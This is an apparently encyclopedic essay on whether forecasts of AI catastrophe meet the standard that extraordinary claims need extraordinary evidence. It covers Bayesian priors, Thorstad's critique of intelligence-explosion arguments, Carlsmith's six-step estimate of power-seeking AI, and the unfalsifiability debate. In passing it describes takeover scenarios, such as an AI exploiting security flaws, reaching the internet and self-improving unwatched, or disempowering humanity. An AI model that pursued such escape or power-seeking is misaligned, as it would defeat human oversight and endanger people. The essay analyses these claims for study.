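# Evidential standards for forecasts of AI catastrophe

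## What the maxim asks for, and why AI catastrophe is hard to test

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are predictions that artificial intelligence will exceed human intelligence and then do enormous harm, up to human extinction. Many forecasters estimate the danger numerically. An extinction forecast, often written p(doom), is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction by a given date. Critics often reply that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a maxim that the American astronomer Carl Sagan popularised. Whether that reply succeeds depends partly on what the maxim means, which is still unsettled after more than two and a half centuries of use. It also depends on whether anyone could gather the evidence before the disaster.

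### From Hume to Sagan

The rule began as an argument about miracles. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what to make of a person who reports seeing a dead man restored to life. In our experience, witnesses usually tell the truth, but the dead always stay dead. Hume argued that we should believe the side with the stronger evidence, but only with the confidence that remains after subtracting the weaker. He concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports.

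Hume also discussed a milder case that matters more for AI. An Indian prince refuses to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", even though water does freeze. Frost was unlike anything the prince had experienced, but it did not contradict his experience, because he had never seen water in a cold climate. He was right to want very strong testimony, though less than a miracle would require. On the face of it, a machine more intelligent than any human is a similar case, since it would be unlike anything we have experienced but would not contradict our experience.

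The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to define "extraordinary" in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 in English translation). He wrote that people sort events into classes and call an event extraordinary when its class has very few members. Drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million is extraordinary, while drawing number 475,813 from a million numbers is just as improbable but seems ordinary because nothing sets that number apart. Laplace concluded that a more extraordinary event needs stronger proof, because the less likely the event is, the more likely it is by comparison that a witness who reports it is lying or mistaken.

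The modern wording comes from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who with Sagan was a founding member of a committee that investigated paranormal claims. Truzzi wrote in *On the Extraordinary* (1978) that "an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof." By "extraordinary" he meant unexpected according to scientific theory, not surprising to a particular person. Telepathy therefore needs stronger proof than Bigfoot, even though Bigfoot sounds stranger to most people, because telepathy would force psychologists to rebuild much of their field, while zoologists could absorb a new ape fairly easily. Truzzi treated all this as a matter of degree, and he insisted that failing to prove a claim does not disprove it.

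Sagan's version appeared in *Broca's Brain* in 1979, in a discussion of levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that stay sharp inside pyramids. The geologist David Deming recounts in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016) that Sagan wanted scientists to pursue extraordinary ideas but placed the burden of proof on those who propose them, so the other side prevails if they do not supply the evidence. Truzzi complained that Sagan's wording had become "almost the war cry of some scoffers", in a passage that a contributor to the American Dialect Society's mailing list quoted under the heading *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*.

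Hume and Laplace wrote mainly about witnesses to past events. A forecast has no witnesses, so the maxim is easier to apply to one in a version that works for any kind of evidence.

### The maxim in odds form

Odds are a probability written as a ratio, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in this form:

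$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds express the prior probability, which is how likely a claim looked before the evidence was considered. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) calls Sagan's maxim essentially a paraphrase of Bayes' theorem, and the particle physicist Louis Lyons makes the same connection in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013).

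Take a claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000. Lifting it to 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, takes a likelihood ratio of 999 ÷ 9 = 111. Even odds take a ratio of 999. Other starting points give very different bars:

| Prior probability | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 | 171 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 | 1,881 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 | 18,981 |
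| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 999,999 | 18,999,981 |

*Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) uses a statistical scale on which a likelihood ratio of 10 counts as "strong evidence". A ratio of 10 would raise the probability of the 1-in-1,000 claim to about 1%. On this reading, extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very large likelihood ratio. The philosopher Robert Larmer also treats it as a matter of strength, not type.

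Ordinary evidence can have a large likelihood ratio. In the chapter on testimony in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace imagines a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. Someone draws one number from an urn of a thousand, and the witness announces number 79. The prior is 1 in 1,000, yet the announcement is 90% likely to be true, because a lying witness would have 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white, and the same witness announces white, the prior is again 1 in 1,000, but a lying witness who has seen a black ball has only one false colour to name. The probability that the white ball was drawn is therefore 9 in 1,008, or under 1%. The likelihood ratio is 8,991 for the announcement of number 79 and 9 for the announcement of white.

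The witness's motive also matters. If the witness has bet on number 79, so that a liar would name it one time in nine, Laplace's 90% falls to 7.5%. Judging a piece of evidence therefore requires asking how likely it would be to turn up if the claim were false.

One also has to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. Lyons describes a counting experiment in which background noise should produce 10 events and a rival hypothesis predicts 100. The experimenters see 31. Noise alone would produce at least that many in fewer than one in ten million runs, which passes the "five sigma" threshold at which particle physicists normally announce a discovery. But 31 events are even less likely under the rival hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio favours noise by about 120 million to one. Similarly, startling behaviour from an AI system is evidence of coming catastrophe only to the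 extent that it is more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't.

Ordinary evidence can add up if the pieces are independent. Ten independent pieces, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises the 1-in-1,000 claim to just above even odds. Laplace gives the example of two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven, who both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn of a hundred numbers. The probability that they are right is 2,079 in 2,080, provided they have no secret agreement. If the less reliable witness is repeating what the other told him, the probability stays at 9 in 10. Similarly, ten pieces of evidence that all trace back to one source multiply the odds by only 2, which raises the 1-in-1,000 claim to 0.2%.

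### Three meanings of "extraordinary"

Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and Deming argues that this let people apply the word to any idea that contradicted majority opinion. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact cooled the climate 12,900 years ago. Critics called it an extraordinary claim, although Deming considers the physical evidence for it significant. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) calls the maxim "dangerously poorly-defined".

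Deming proposes a strict definition, which he attributes to Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a mass of observations contradicts it exactly, and extraordinary evidence is a correspondingly large number of observations supporting it. By this standard, the first proposal for an aeroplane was not extraordinary. People had watched countless stones fall, but those observations did not contradict the proposal because stones have no engines or wings.

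The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the definition is too narrow. Hume's prince had no contrary observations of water in the cold, yet Hume still thought the prince needed very strong testimony. The number of observations is also a poor measure of the strength of evidence, as Laplace's witness shows.

"Extraordinary" can mean that a claim is improbable beforehand, that it contradicts established theory, or that it would have enormous consequences if true. Improbability raises the evidence needed by definition, since it is the prior. Conflict with established theory also raises it, because a lot of past data usually supports the theory. Lyons suggests a threshold of more than eight sigma for a claim that neutrinos travel faster than light, but only three for a way of producing top quarks that standard theory already predicted.

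The formula has no term for consequences. For example, the probability that an asteroid will hit a given spot does not depend on how many people live there.

The stakes of a claim don't change how probable it is. Lyons's own table may seem to suggest otherwise, because it lists "impact" among the considerations behind each threshold, and he cites the high impact of supersymmetry, a theory that would double the number of fundamental particles, as one reason to ask for seven sigma. But these thresholds are for claiming a discovery, which is an act, and a mistaken announcement does more harm when the subject is important. High stakes can also be a reason to act on a small probability.

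The stakes of a claim can affect how far to trust the person making it. Pascal argued for obeying witnesses who promise an infinity of happy lives. Laplace replied that the size of the promise counts against the witnesses, since liars would have every interest in promising that much. It is also reasonable to ask whether someone gains from telling a frightening or reassuring story about AI. The answer affects how much weight their testimony deserves, but not the strength of any other evidence they offer.

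The strangeness of a claim is also a poor guide to how much evidence it needs. McMahon's *Carl Sagan was wrong* cites the old factoid that everyone regularly inhales molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. It sounds absurd, but textbook figures and a little arithmetic are enough to support it. A breath contains about as many molecules as the atmosphere contains breaths, so after thorough mixing each breath should hold roughly one of Caesar's. A chapter on astrobiology that shares Deming's title, *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, likewise argues that the maxim is a sound response to claims that are improbable or contradict well-supported science, but an irrational one to claims that are merely amazing.

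### Where the prior comes from

For an event with no precedent, much of the argument is about the prior. The usual method is to pick a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. Under Laplace's formula, if something has failed to happen on *n* occasions, the probability that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). Taking history to be five thousand years long, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* notes that the probability of the unprecedented event shrinks with each occasion but never reaches zero.

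The formula doesn't specify which occasions to count. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years without going extinct, which gives about 1 chance in 300,000 for the coming year. But only survivors can make such a count, and machines more intelligent than humans didn't exist in any of those years. If we count only encounters with such machines, *n* is zero and the formula returns 1/2, which is its starting assumption. Deming's aeroplane raises the same problem, because it was unclear whether to class it with stones.

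Laplace recognized the limits of this method, adding that his probability for the next sunrise is far too low for anyone who understands why the sun rises. Knowing how something works can justify a higher or lower probability than a count of past cases would give. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether anyone has that kind of knowledge yet.

A prior can also change without any new discovery. In *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an astronomer reports having once put the chance that an earlier technological species had lived on Earth very close to zero, presuming that it would have left obvious traces, and now considers it merely low. The same work warns against confusing the claim that other people's prior is too small with the claim that the hypothesis is nearly certain once the evidence is in. This confusion is common in arguments about AI risk.

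### Four claims, each with its own prior

At least four claims are in dispute:

- Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task, is possible.
- It will come soon.
- It could cause a catastrophe.
- It almost certainly will.

The claim of possibility is about what physics and computation allow, with no deadline. "Soon" adds a date, so rates of progress become relevant. "Could" requires only that some path to disaster is likely enough to worry about, while "almost certainly will" requires that nearly every path leads to disaster, whatever precautions people take. Evidence for one of these claims may barely support the next. For instance, rapid progress suggests an early date but does not by itself show whether people could control the result.

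The probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe by a given date is the probability that someone builds it by then, multiplied by the probability that, if built by then, it causes a catastrophe by that date. If the first probability is 50% and the second is 10%, the result is 5%. That is high enough to say that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe by that date, but far too low to say that it almost certainly will. For the result to reach 95%, both probabilities must be at least 95%. Some people make only the conditional claim that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal if anyone built it. They can believe this while thinking the technology is a century away, so evidence of slow progress doesn't count against their claim.

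The evidence needed differs just as much. Someone who starts at a 10% probability of catastrophe, given superintelligence, already accepts that it could happen, but needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 171 to reach 95%. Confident denial also needs support. Putting the risk at 1 in 1,000 means giving odds of 999 to 1 against, which requires a reference class or a theory. As Truzzi pointed out, unproved does not mean disproved, so a lack of proof that AI will be catastrophic does not establish a very low probability.

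### Why the catastrophe claims are hard to test

Claims that superintelligence is possible or near can be tested in fairly ordinary ways. A forecaster names an ability and a date, and others check whether AI has that ability by then. Claims that superintelligence could, or almost certainly will, cause a catastrophe are harder to check.

If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, we can check the forecasts by counting whether it rained on about thirty of them. Forecasts about the arrival of superintelligence cannot be checked this way, because it has not happened before and, if the most pessimistic forecasters are right, it will happen only once. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 10% was right.

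If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Forecasting researchers grade predictions with a scoring rule, a formula that compares stated probabilities with what happened. A common one, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives, they score 0.01 and 0.000001, so the second forecaster does better. Because survival is the only outcome anyone could score, scoring always favours the lower forecast, whatever the true risk was.

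Survival would be weak evidence for one of those two forecasters over the other anyway, because one gave it a 90% chance and the other 99.9%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.11. It would be stronger evidence against someone who had given extinction a 95% chance, with a ratio of about 20 in favor of the forecaster who gave it 0.1%. So the passage of time can test a forecast of near-certain doom by a fixed date much better than a forecast of moderate risk. After a catastrophe short of extinction, survivors could grade the forecasts, but the harm would already have happened.

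Direct evidence is also hard to get. The best way to learn how a superintelligent system behaves would be to watch one, but that requires building it, and if the forecasts are correct, the experiment would cause the disaster. Researchers can study weaker systems instead, but Deming's aeroplane example again poses a difficulty. He accepts past trials as contrary evidence only if their circumstances were identical in every respect. By that standard, tests of today's AI could neither support nor undermine a forecast about superintelligence. Bayes' rule is less strict. Under it, a test on a weaker system is evidence if its result is more likely on one view than on the other, though the likelihood ratio will usually be closer to 1 the more the tested system differs from the feared one. Some also offer a formal argument that the risk may be beyond the reach of present science.

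Until a catastrophe happens, the evidence about its likelihood comes in small, indirect pieces, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on whether the pieces are independent. A dozen experiments on close variants of one model, or a dozen experts who have all read the same few arguments, may provide little more evidence than one.

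## The case that the claim is extraordinary and the evidence is weak

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave one of the bluntest versions of the sceptical reply on the Lex Fridman podcast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break the arguments of Fridman's guests into premises, including premises the guests relied on but never voiced. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled reconstructions without reservation. Andreessen was talking about existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. His argument comes out like this:

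| Premise | Stated? |
|---|---|
| 1. Arguments for existential risk from AI lack testable hypotheses, predictive models or falsifiability. | Stated |
| 2. Claims that lack these are religious speculation, not science. | Stated |
| 3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. | Stated |
| 4. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary. | Unstated |
| 5. The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI able to destroy the world yet derailed by code bugs or blind rule-following. | Stated |
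| 6. A self-contradictory argument cannot be a sound scientific claim. | Unstated |
| 7. Arguments that are both unfalsifiable and self-contradictory are unfounded speculation. | Unstated |
| 8. So the arguments for AI risk are unfalsifiable speculation. | Unstated |
| 9. They are also unsound, because they contradict themselves. | Unstated |
| 10. So they are unfounded speculation. | Unstated |

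Leaving premises out is normal in conversation, and Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of the conclusions they studied. But the maxim applies only if premise 4 is true, and Andreessen gives no reason to believe it. He also never compares the existing evidence with the amount he would require. Premise 1 comes closest, but it is a separate charge about falsifiability.

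Premise 5 is weak because a system could be very good at achieving goals without having the goals its designers intended. On the same podcast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, described a scenario that may be wrong but isn't contradictory, in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet and improves itself on computers that nobody is watching.

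A better version of the sceptical case would explain why the claim has a low prior. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position rigorously. The philosopher David Thorstad has made one of the most detailed academic attempts.

### Thorstad's target

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) criticizes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1966 argument that a machine far better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good reasoned that it could therefore build a better successor, which could build a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion".

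Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until a fundamental break in human history leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and in control of humanity's fate. He is willing to grant that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim about growth.

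The growth has to be very fast. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take about 20 years. Most advocates therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the total approaches infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

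The growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed. Thorstad argues that a record of rapid growth does not show that the growth will continue across many orders of magnitude.

His first reason for doubt is the maxim. He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, so he is using the odds form, and he says that advocates "owe us many excellent reasons" for expecting such unusual growth. This sets a high standard of evidence but isn't really evidence against the hypothesis, and his other four reasons have to show why the standard should be so high.

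### The arguments for an explosion

Thorstad thinks the leading philosophical defences are much too weak. David Chalmers argued that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main evidence was that Alan Turing had only slightly more design ability than an average person, yet he could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

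Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He divides the effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality, by "recalcitrance", which is how much effort each further gain requires:

$$\text{rate of intelligence growth} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Suppose an AI does the research on itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then *dI/dt = kI*, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that each gain makes the next one easier. Then

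$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^2, \qquad I(t) = \frac{I_0}{1 - kI_0t}$$

and intelligence becomes infinite at time 1/(*kI*₀). Everything depends on that assumption. Bostrom supports it by supposing that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he describes as roughly in line with Moore's law (the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with software advances.

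However, the effort was not constant. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on labour and equipment, so recalcitrance was, if anything, rising. I think this objection succeeds against Bostrom's use of the history, but it doesn't settle how AI software behaves.

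### Four reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad published in 2024, when AI systems did little AI research. They now do a lot. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development work that AI did with only broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which treats an explosion as possible and discusses most of Thorstad's obstacles. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

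**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. He accepts that AI might be better than humans at research, but argues that the difficulty comes from the problems, whoever works on them.

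This argument leaves out growth in the research workforce. Under Moore's law, chips kept improving while research productivity collapsed, because the number of researchers grew. If better AI means more and better AI researchers, progress can accelerate even though each advance is harder than the last. Chan and colleagues express the balance between growing difficulty and a growing workforce as a number, *r*. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

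That partly answers Thorstad. The estimates come from limited data and a simplified model. They also share the weakness he found in Chalmers's argument, since a value of *r* measured over one stretch of history cannot show that *r* will stay above 1 across many orders of magnitude.

A single bottleneck can stall an AI's self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster.

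The evaluation nonprofit METR looked inside Anthropic for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

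This is weaker evidence for an explosion than it sounds. By the same arithmetic, a twofold speed-up is possible even if nearly half of the work cannot be accelerated. A bottleneck that will limit progress at ten times the old pace may not be noticeable at twice the old pace. Outsiders also have to take much of the finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

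At least one step in AI research, choosing a promising direction, may be hard to automate. Developers can train AI intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check a choice of research direction as quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. Large training runs, which can take three months or more, could also limit progress.

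Finite resources and the laws of physics also limit growth. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and that new factories cost billions of dollars.

These facts are about hardware, but the explosion that worries Chan and colleagues would come from better software running on existing chips. Hardware still matters because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The limited data suggest that a software explosion cannot happen if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments are good enough. Nobody yet knows which is true, so this constraint remains serious.

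**Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad finds hard to believe. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

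How convincing this is depends on the scale used to measure performance. In the Elo system used to rate chess players, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially, and says that nobody has. The length of the tasks that AI can complete is now a strong candidate, though it may not measure intelligence. METR tracks this length, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds new results.

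These four reasons also overlap. Moore's law is evidence for three of them, so they shouldn't be multiplied together as if they were independent. On the whole, the developments of 2026 have made a large acceleration of AI research much less extraordinary than it was when Thorstad wrote. They lend far less support to the claim he attacks, which is that the acceleration will continue until machines are to us as we are to mice. Chan and colleagues say that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion.

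### A chain of uncertain steps

Catastrophe might not require an intelligence explosion. Thorstad welcomes arguments that do without one, but thinks their proponents have more to explain. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have more time to react. If it lacks near-magical powers, proponents have to explain how it could permanently ruin humanity through hacking, money and influence, when even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that.

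One of his examples is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The report concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and represent their situation accurately enough to predict what gaining power would let them do.

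| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
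| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Sceptics argue that a story can be improbable even when each step is plausible. Carlsmith gives four of his six steps a probability above 50%, yet the product of all six is about 5%. Vivid accounts of an AI takeover tend to make this easy to miss, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to be true.

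In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to his six probabilities are enough to roughly produce that increase. If the first five rise by no more than eleven percentage points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, and the last stays the same, the product is 10%. Treating the first two steps as certain and leaving the other four unchanged gives 9.9%.

Critics of the method say that splitting a claim into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate in August 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver pictured six hurdles and gave Trump even odds at each. Trump's win cannot by itself prove that 2% was wrong, but the method had an obvious problem. A candidate who clears the first three hurdles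 has shown that he is stronger than expected, so his odds at the fourth should be better than even.

If powerful AI systems had already acted in ways their developers didn't intend and done a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that the problem is hard and that our defences are poor. The later steps toward catastrophe should then look more likely than they do now. People also hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, and the effect compounds across steps. If someone divides a claim that deserves 80% into four parts and gives each part 80%, the result is 41%. A single chain of steps also leaves out every other route to the same disaster.

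Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make survival look unlikely, just as it can make catastrophe look unlikely. If surviving superintelligence requires six separate things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, multiplying gives only a 26% chance of survival. A person who distrusts this method when it makes catastrophe look unlikely should distrust it here too.

Carlsmith's report avoids the crudest form of the error because its probabilities are explicitly conditional on the earlier steps. Whether he raised the later ones enough is a matter of judgement, and his revision suggests that he came to think the total was too low. The conjunction argument is still good against near-certainty. To reach 95% over six steps, the average step has to be more than 99% likely, so anyone who forecasts almost certain doom should be able to say why each step is so unlikely to fail, or why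 there are so many other routes. But the argument does little to show that the risk is negligible, because a prior of 5% is far above the one-in-a-million priors for which the maxim requires the strongest evidence.

### Marcus on the missing last step

In September 2026 the dispute reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, published a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had been viewed over 110 million times. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade.

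The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered the next day in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts him as a good witness to what people at these companies believe, but sees less reason to think that they understand how the world works outside their technical field. This distinction is sensible because Coxon could observe his colleagues' fears, but neither he nor they could observe the event they feared.

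Marcus's main objection is that, even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over the world and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen this done with "nuance and sophistication". He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt so far, but finds its account of the extinction unconvincing. He thinks such writers underrate humanity and are in effect predicting a war without knowing anything about how wars work.

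He says that AI is already causing harm, that many of its risks are real, and that the growing power of the leading companies is highly dangerous. He blames the forecasters for part of this, arguing that every warning that AI will kill everyone brings in more investment. That may be true, and it would be a good reason for forecasters to choose their words carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are correct.

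His position is also narrower than his title may suggest. The title has a deadline of 2030, and he writes in the essay that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. In another post from the same period, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he describes his disagreement with Coxon as one about timing and exaggeration. His objection to the extinction claim also doesn't rule out the catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain, where humanity could permanently lose control of its future while billions of people remain alive.

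When asked for a detailed mechanism, Yudkowsky and others usually reply that an amateur who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move, and that a superintelligence would likewise win by means we can't foresee. They are right that we can forecast who will win without forecasting how. But we are confident about the grandmaster because we have records of many games between strong and weak players, all under the same rules. We have no record of any contest between humanity and a superintelligence, and exterminating a species spread over the whole planet is much harder than winning a game.

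## The charge that forecasts of catastrophe cannot be proved wrong

Some critics not only ask for more evidence but argue that no observation could count against forecasts of AI catastrophe. Andreessen made this charge in passing, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes it at length. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are not neutral, since they co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that its work will destroy the world. They respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they consider it the closest thing to a standard case for doom.

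### Predictions about earlier systems

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that future AIs trained with anything like today's methods will want things very different from what people want, and that once these AIs are more powerful than us, they will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want. Their argument rests mainly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but it gave us a taste for ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Training an AI to be helpful could likewise leave it with desires that nobody chose.

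Barnett and colleagues want a theory that has evidence behind it and makes testable predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they call a theory of how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. They complain that the chapter containing the book's main argument has a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens and over 1,400 words about a fictional AI company, but effectively no empirical research. The book's online supplement lists real cases of AI misbehaviour, though the two sides disagree about what those cases show.

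Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining the evidence only after it arrives. The pair were writing about the dangers of AI long before modern language models existed. Their critics say they predicted neither these models nor how easily systems this capable could be made to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both. If the theory's inventors could not use it to predict today's AI, we have less reason to trust the predictions they draw from it about superintelligence. The theory could still be true, since people can fail to see what their own theory implies.

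Barnett and colleagues also think evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. Evolution can shape behaviour only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, directly adjusts all of a network's internal numbers. They think AI training is more like human learning. For example, someone raised where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree. In a line-by-line rebuttal, a commenter who signs as S.K. points out that such teaching works less well for extramarital sex, which people have despite being taught it is wrong.

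Neither analogy settles the matter. By adjusting a network's numbers, developers can finely control how it behaves on the training examples, but networks that behave identically on those examples can behave differently elsewhere. The dispute is therefore about how far good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Researchers can study that in existing models, so the theory can yield at least some of the early predictions that Barnett and colleagues ask for.

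### Popper's criterion and its Bayesian counterpart

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. LessWrong's *Falsifiability* gives the usual example, "All swans are white", which a single black swan would refute. Popper meant this as a test of whether a claim is scientific, not whether it is true.

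Read literally, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book can be proved wrong, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence and people survived. A forecast with a deadline can also be proved wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky once claiming that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", which proved false. Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. A forecast of doom with no deadline cannot be proved wrong, since no period of survival, however long, contradicts it. The charge against the book is that, in practice, it offers no safe way to test its claim before someone builds a superintelligence.

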